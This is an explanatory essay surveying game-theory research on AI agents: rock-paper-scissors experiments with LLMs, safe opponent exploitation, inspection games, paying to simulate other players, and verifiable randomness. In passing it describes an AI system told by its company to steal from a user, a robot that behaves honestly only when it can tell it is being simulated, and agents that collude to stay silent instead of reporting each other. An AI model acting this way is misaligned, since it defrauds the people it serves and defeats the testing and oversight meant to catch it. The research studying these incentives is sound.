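A predictable agent loses only to opponents that can find its pattern, and language models are getting better at this. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared their results with those of 411 people. Seven of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the rules sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse as the games went on. Neither the people nor the models beat the program with the most complex rule.

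The other eight programs looked for patterns in the player's own moves. Against the two hardest of them, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, and the three stronger models did only slightly better than random play. These programs always played the counter to the move they predicted, so a player who worked out the prediction could have won every time.

To see why nobody did, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that imitate each player's choices. The program that best imitated the human players only counted how often the opponent made each move. The programs for the Gemini models also took the previous move into account, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept a still larger table. None of the programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent was predicting the player's moves. The programs are only hypotheses about how the players think, but they fit the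 results against the pattern-seeking opponents.

Language models can write programs that do take this step. The best rock-paper-scissors player in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) is one such program. It looks for patterns up to eight moves long, estimates which move its opponent expects it to play, and counters the opponent's reply to that move. An agent whose moves a chatbot can't predict may still lose to a program the chatbot has written.

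A model may detect a pattern in its opponent's play without using it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had open language models play repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained simple statistical models to estimate those probabilities from the language models' internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate than the ones the language models gave when asked. Choosing the best action based on the more accurate estimates would have raised the language models' payoffs in about 95% of the games.

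Stating the prediction explicitly may help. *SAGE* (2026) has a language-model agent keep a running probability for each of several common opponent types. In most cases the agent settled on one type within fifteen games, though it misidentified two types in the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

### Exploiting others safely

An agent that always plays 50/50 in matching pennies averages 0 against any opponent, which protects it from exploitation but keeps it from exploiting a predictable opponent. Against a mismatcher who always plays heads, it could win every round by playing heads too. Yang (2025) saw models make this trade-off in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* Each player in the game has seven horses of different speeds and enters one per round without knowing the other's choice. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, and the software privately offered each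 player a random choice every round. When the prompt explained the equilibrium, the stronger models tended to accept the offer against each other, but against weaker models they ignored it and exploited the weaker models' habits.

This is sensible if the habits are real. But an agent that leaves equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, and the opponent may have intended this. Suppose a mismatcher plays heads 50 times in a row as bait. If the matcher has been playing 50/50, the mismatcher loses nothing on average. Once the matcher commits to heads, the mismatcher switches to tails and wins. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) warns of such counter-exploitation and advises staying at equilibrium if the early rounds reveal no clear weakness. It also points out that the usual method, counting the opponent's past moves, assumes that each move is an independent draw. Under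 that method, an opponent who alternates between heads and tails would look the same as a fair coin.

Safe exploitation limits how much an agent risks when it tries to exploit an opponent. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), the agent starts with a strategy that guarantees an average payoff. It may switch to any strategy whose worst-case average is below that guarantee by no more than a set safety budget, and this limit applies even when it is only experimenting to learn about its opponent. With a budget of 0.1 in matching pennies, the matcher may play heads between 45% and 55% of the time. If the mismatcher plays heads 80% of the time, a matcher at 55% earns an average of 0.06 per round, with a worst-case average loss of 0.1.

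Another method accounts explicitly for the agent's doubts about its prediction. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the restricted Nash response, in which the agent assumes that its opponent follows the predicted strategy with probability c and otherwise plays the best counter to the agent's own strategy. Suppose the matcher again predicts 80% heads. If it always plays heads, it expects to earn 0.6 when the prediction is right and to lose 1 when it faces the counter. This is worthwhile only if 0.6c is greater than 1 − c, so the matcher should stay at 50/50 unless it is more than 62.5% sure of its prediction. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on restricted responses with an exact calculation of the worst case and a schedule that depends on the agent's confidence. The calculation is possible only in games small enough to solve.

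An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that do this by using gifts, which are moves that leave the opponent worse off even against equilibrium play. Suppose matching pennies had a time limit, and a player who missed it lost 1 point to the other. If the opponent ran out of time, the agent would gain 1 point and could then risk up to that much in later rounds while still being sure of averaging at least 0 overall.

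A lucky win does not count as a gift, because a player who becomes predictable after one can still lose on average. Suppose the matcher tosses a fair coin in round one, then plays heads for certain in round two if it won, or tosses again if it lost. Against an opponent who knows this plan, it either wins 1 and then loses 1, or loses 1 and then breaks even on average, so its average total over the two rounds is −0.5. Ordinary matching pennies contains no gifts, because heads and tails have the same expected payoff against a 50/50 opponent. Any attempt to exploit an opponent in that game therefore risks losing on average.

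### Games in which nobody gains from your loss

Exploitability matters when one agent would profit from another's losses. Neither driver on the narrow road would profit from the other's losses, so they have no reason to hide their moves from each other.

The habits that made models lose at matching pennies helped them in games that reward coordination. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for moves without reasoning, pairs of the same model almost always settled on one equilibrium of the stag hunt. They also tested a game in which two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. For three of the four models, pairs chose the opera together in nearly every round. When the models reasoned first, the player who preferred football began to insist on it, and the two met less often. Without reasoning, that player had done worse from the arrangement,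 because going along gave the other player its preferred evening almost every time.

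## What agents can reveal about themselves

The two drivers on the narrow road want to be predictable, so each can announce which side she will take. A player of matching pennies can't safely announce her move, but she can safely disclose some other things. An agent might reveal its policy (the probability of each action), its code, private information such as its payoffs, or the result of a random draw before it acts.

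In the game between Holmes and Moriarty, Moriarty could publish his equilibrium odds of 60% for Dover without lowering his average score, because by the minimax theorem they secure him an average of 40 points even if Holmes knows them. But if Holmes learns the result of Moriarty's draw before choosing, that average falls to −20. When Moriarty draws Dover, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty gets 0. When Moriarty draws Canterbury, Holmes goes on to Dover and Moriarty gets −50.

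Another agent that reads an agent's code can predict its move if the program uses a fixed rule or a stored seed, but can learn only the probability of each move if the program draws a private random number when it acts.

An agent can also give away private information through its behaviour. Suppose a buyer with a secret limit of $100 always opens at 70% of its limit. A seller who knows this rule can work out the limit from the first offer of $70. If the buyer instead opens at a random percentage between 50 and 90, an offer of $70 fits any limit from about $78 to $140. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tests such randomized policies in 3,000 simulated negotiations. It suggests that a buyer should announce that it randomizes, since a seller who knows that guessing is unreliable may negotiate more cooperatively. This remains a conjecture. The protection from randomizing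 also assumes that the seller only observes, and a seller who made offers designed to probe the limit might learn more.

### An inspection game

An agent sometimes gains by publishing its odds. Suppose a firm gains 1 from breaking a rule if nobody inspects it, loses 9 if an inspector comes, and gets 0 from complying. If the inspector comes with probability r, breaking the rule earns the firm (1 − r) − 9r = 1 − 10r on average, so any rate above 10% deters it.

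Suppose also that the inspector loses 1 by visiting and 10 from an unseen violation, and that a visit prevents the damage from a violation. If neither side announces anything, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the firm complied, the inspector would stay home, the firm would then violate, the inspector would visit, and the firm would comply again. In equilibrium, the inspector visits 10% of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time, which makes each indifferent between its two choices.

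The table compares this equilibrium with two announcements that the firms believe.

| What the inspector announces | What the firms do | Inspector's average cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% violate | 1 |
| a rate of 11% | all comply | 0.11 |
| a list of the 11% it will visit | the 89% not on the list violate | 9.01 |

Announcing the inspection rate reduces the inspector's cost by almost nine tenths and leaves the firms no worse off, since their average payoff is 0 in equilibrium too. If the inspector instead announced the list of firms it would inspect, it could prevent violations only by putting every firm on the list, at a cost of 1 each.

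The announcement works only if it binds the inspector. Once all the firms comply, every visit wastes money, and a firm that suspects the inspector of skipping visits will start to violate the rules. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), describes this kind of leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it, as a natural fit for inspections.

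Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that this advantage is general. They compare two-player games in which both players choose at once with versions in which a leader first commits to a mixed strategy and the other player then gives a best response. They prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it gets in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the original game. For Nash equilibria, this is mainly because the leader can always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. An indifferent follower might choose something worse for the leader, but the leader can usually prevent this by changing its probabilities slightly, as the inspector does by moving from 10% to 11%.

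Committing can also settle which equilibrium the players reach. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that in almost all games the leader, the player who commits, has only one possible equilibrium payoff. For instance, if one of the two drivers commits to keeping left, the other keeps left too and both get 1.

Most of these results fail when there are three or more players. They also compare moving first with moving simultaneously, but an agent may do better still by moving second. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to a fair coin breaks even, while a player who waits and sees the other's coin wins every time. Leshem and Tabbach make this point about law enforcement in *Commitment versus Flexibility*. An authority that lets offenders move first can adjust its enforcement to the violations that occur, so it does not always benefit from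 committing in advance.

### Paying to look

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, one player can pay to find out exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice can let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Bobble gains more by stealing whenever Alice trusts it, so she leaves her money in the bank.

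Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she did this every time, Bobble would always be honest, so Alice would skip the test to save the fee, and Bobble would start to steal. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. Bobble steals with probability 7%, so without testing Alice would lose an average of $7,000 to theft, the same as the fee. Alice tests five times in six, so stealing succeeds one time in six and earns Bobble $25,000 on average, the same as honesty. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

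If the fee falls, Bobble steals less often. Alice simulates at the same rate, because that rate has to keep Bobble indifferent and the fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble steals 1% of the time and Alice averages $23,750. Above $20,000, simulating isn't worth the fee.

The paper proves that simulation, if it takes few enough resources, creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in nearly every game where lack of trust is the only obstacle. These are games where both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a definite action. But the old equilibrium can remain. If Alice expects Bobble to steal almost every time, she won't bother to simulate, and Bobble has no reason to become honest.

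In zero-sum games, simulation can benefit only the simulator. In matching pennies, for example, a matcher who could see the mismatcher's move for any fee below 1 would always pay it, and the mismatcher would lose every round.

More surprisingly, the simulator can end up worse off, even if simulation is free and optional. In the following game, Rhea can simulate Carl, and her payoff is listed first.

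| | Carl goes left | Carl goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rhea goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Rhea goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going left is better for Carl whatever Rhea does. Without simulation, he therefore goes left and Rhea goes down, which gives her 2 and him 1. But if Carl knows that Rhea will simulate him before she moves, he can commit to going right. Her best response is then to go up, which gives her only 1 and him 2.

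Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners could start a business that pays each of them 100, after which one would put his share in an account with a four-letter password. The other partner wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she can simulate him, she can learn the password and take his share. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither of them gets the 100.

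### What private randomness changes

A private source of randomness would save the partnership. Kovařík and colleagues study a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals the probabilities of an agent's choices but not the choices it ends up making. The partner would then learn only that he picks his password at random. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games this weaker simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players when full simulation does not.

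In games that are only about trust, though, private randomness can make simulation useless. Suppose Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that Bob has sent. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each, and if it steals, Alice loses her $100,000 to Bob. Simulation costs $2,000. If it reveals what the robot will do, an equilibrium like the one with Bobble gives Alice an average of $17,600 and Bob $20,000. If it reveals only the robot's odds, this equilibrium unravels:

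1. Suppose Bob sends a robot that is always honest. He could gain by sending one that is honest only 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it after simulating it.
2. He can continue down to 85%, where Alice expects to gain $2,000 from the loan, just enough to cover the fee.
3. Once she has simulated the robot, she has already spent the fee. She will therefore lend to any robot that is honest at least 83.3% of the time, the rate at which the loan itself breaks even, and Bob goes down to that.
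4. The loan now earns Alice nothing, so paying to simulate loses money. If she lent blindly, Bob would send a thief. She therefore keeps her money.

Bob would be better off if he could not randomize, because Alice could then learn exactly what his robot would do.

A safer option can restore some of the trust. Suppose Alice can also make a partly protected loan, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot is honest and limits the theft to $25,000 if it isn't. The robot can't tell which kind of loan it has received. Alice prefers the unprotected loan only if the robot is honest at least 88.2% of the time. Just below that rate, she switches to the protected loan and Bob's average payoff drops from about $29,400 to about $11,800, so he has a reason not to make the robot any less honest than that.

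At a fee of $2,000, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time in equilibrium and a thief the other 8%. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise makes the protected loan. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both do better than with no loan, but Alice gets much less than she would if she could foresee the robot's action.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that learning the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. Bob, the simulated player, could then promise to punish Alice for every move except the one he wants, and to leave her with only what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She would gain nothing to make up for the resources the simulation uses.

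All these results assume that Alice simulates the agent she will actually meet. Bob could give her false code or replace the robot afterwards. The robot must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real transaction, or it could behave honestly only when tested. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* warns that this may become difficult to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### Players who may give themselves away

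Players may also reveal their choices by accident. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) considers two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a little by suing and loses a lot if it is sued. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak.

Suppose suing gains a firm 1, being sued costs 50, and each firm thinks there is a 3% chance that the other will hear of its plan to sue and sue in return. A firm that sues then gains 1 but adds an expected loss of 1.5, so neither firm sues. In general, the firms cooperate if the chance of a leak multiplied by the cost of being sued exceeds the gain from suing. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

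In ordinary game theory, a player who considers a different strategy assumes that the others' strategies stay the same. Halpern and Pass let players believe that the others would change theirs too. Players can then rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Cooperating is not ruled out, because its best result for a firm is 0, which is better than the worst result of suing, −49.

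The test can still settle some games completely. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and a player who names the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 earns at most 1, and naming any other number earns at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. The same argument then removes 2, then 3, and so on until only 10 is left. Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies left after all such removals are exactly those that players can choose if they are rational, each expects the others to stay rational no matter what she does herself, each expects the others to expect this, and so on.

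In matching pennies, the test rules out neither face, because either could win 1 or lose 1. The timing of a leak still matters. If there is a 3% chance that the mismatcher sees the matcher's coin before choosing, the matcher loses an average of 0.03 per round, even with a fair toss. Learning only that the matcher will toss a fair coin gives the mismatcher no advantage.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A player may fear, for example, that the other player will sense their guilt if they decide to defect. This is plausible for people who meet face to face. But cooperation depends on what players believe about leaks, and those beliefs may be false. A firm whose directors wrongly believe that their plans leak will cooperate as reliably as one whose plans do leak, until the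 directors learn otherwise.

### Programs that see part of each other

Program equilibrium assumes that each program can read all of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each program only a belief about its opponent, which is a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The belief depends on the opponent's actual program, but several programs may produce the same belief. For instance, an agent might learn only which model family the other belongs to.

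Whether agents can keep cooperating depends on exactly what they learn about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays $3 each, suppose two programs cooperate whenever they learn that their opponent comes from the same family. A player can then get $4 by submitting a program from that family that always defects. Cooperation can last only if a program that switched to defecting would look different to its opponent.

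In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency generally allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. The researchers treat this as a warning, because cooperation between agents can be collusion against somebody else. If two agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct, both may gain by staying silent, and greater transparency makes that silence easier to sustain.

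The same incentive appears when agents read strategies written as text. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), two players take turns deciding whether to share a prize or keep it, and each reads the other's full strategy before deciding. For a prize of 10, the paper's formula gives each player a payoff of 1.79 if the prize is shared. If one player keeps it all, that player gets 2.40 and the other gets 0. Over two turns, each player gets 3.58 if both share and 2.40 if both keep the prize. Each player therefore gains from a strategy that others can easily recognize as cooperative, as long as the text determines what the player does.

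### Randomness that others can check afterwards

The firms have reason to doubt an inspector that announces a rate of 11%, since it could save money by visiting nobody, or spare its friends and blame chance. The inspector needs random draws that the firms can't predict beforehand but can check afterwards.

A method called commit and reveal makes this possible. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code. Suppose there are 100 firms, numbered from 0 to 99:

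1. The inspector picks a secret number from 0 to 99 at random, say 37, adds a long random string, and publishes the hash of the two together.
2. A public lottery then draws another number from 0 to 99, say 85.
3. The inspector adds the numbers and keeps the last two digits of the sum. Here 37 + 85 = 122, which gives 22. It visits eleven firms in a row, numbers 22 to 32, all on the same day. (After firm 99, the count continues from 0.)
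4. Afterwards, the inspector publishes the number 37 and the string. Anyone can check that they produce the published hash, and that the inspector visited the right firms.

The firms can't work out the list in advance because they don't know the secret number, and the random string stops them from finding it by hashing all 100 possible numbers and looking for a match. The inspector can't choose which firms to visit because it had to fix its number before the lottery. Every firm therefore has an 11% chance of a visit.

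The lottery is essential because a hash alone proves that the inspector chose its number in advance, but not that it chose at random. A player of matching pennies who committed to heads every time would also pass every check.

Commit and reveal has other weaknesses. An inspector that dislikes the result can refuse to reveal its number and say it has lost the string, so there must be a penalty for failing to reveal. The inspector also knows the list before the visits and could warn a friend. Because it must publish its secret, it needs a new one for every round.

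A verifiable random function avoids the need for new secrets. The inspector keeps one secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as "firm 22, 3 May", the inspector uses the secret key to compute one number, which looks random to anyone without the key, and a proof that the number is correct. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the inspector visits a firm whenever that firm's number for the day is below 0.11. At the end of the day, the inspector publishes the numbers and proofs for all the firms, including those it didn't visit. Anyone can check the numbers with the public key, but the published numbers and proofs don't help anyone predict the next day's numbers.

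The inspector could still cheat by choosing a key that spares a friend. A given firm has a 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, chance of escaping a visit for ten days in a row, so the inspector would need to try only about three keys to find one that spares the friend for that long. To prevent this, each input should include a public lottery number drawn after the inspector registers its key.

Players can also use checkable randomness to settle disputes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can verify by watching the game. In one example, two countries claim the same seaway. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. The paper suggests that each country first write its choice on a slip of paper, and that both then carry out an outcome that depends on the two slips. If one country writes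 "navy" and the other writes "announcement", a lottery gives the first country 8 and the second −1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise gives the first −1 and the second 8. The averages are 5 and 2, so the second country gains and the first loses nothing, provided that they write what they would otherwise have done. A country that draws −1 has reason to suspect the lottery, so the paper suggests using cryptographic coin flipping or public randomness to make it checkable.

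Publishing past draws is safe only if future draws don't depend on them. If an inspector can make exactly one visit in ten days and the firm knows it, a visit on day 3 leaves the firm free to break the rules for the remaining seven. Agents also have to keep their keys secret, which may be harder for a software agent than for an inspector with a safe, since an opponent that copies the agent's memory also copies the key.
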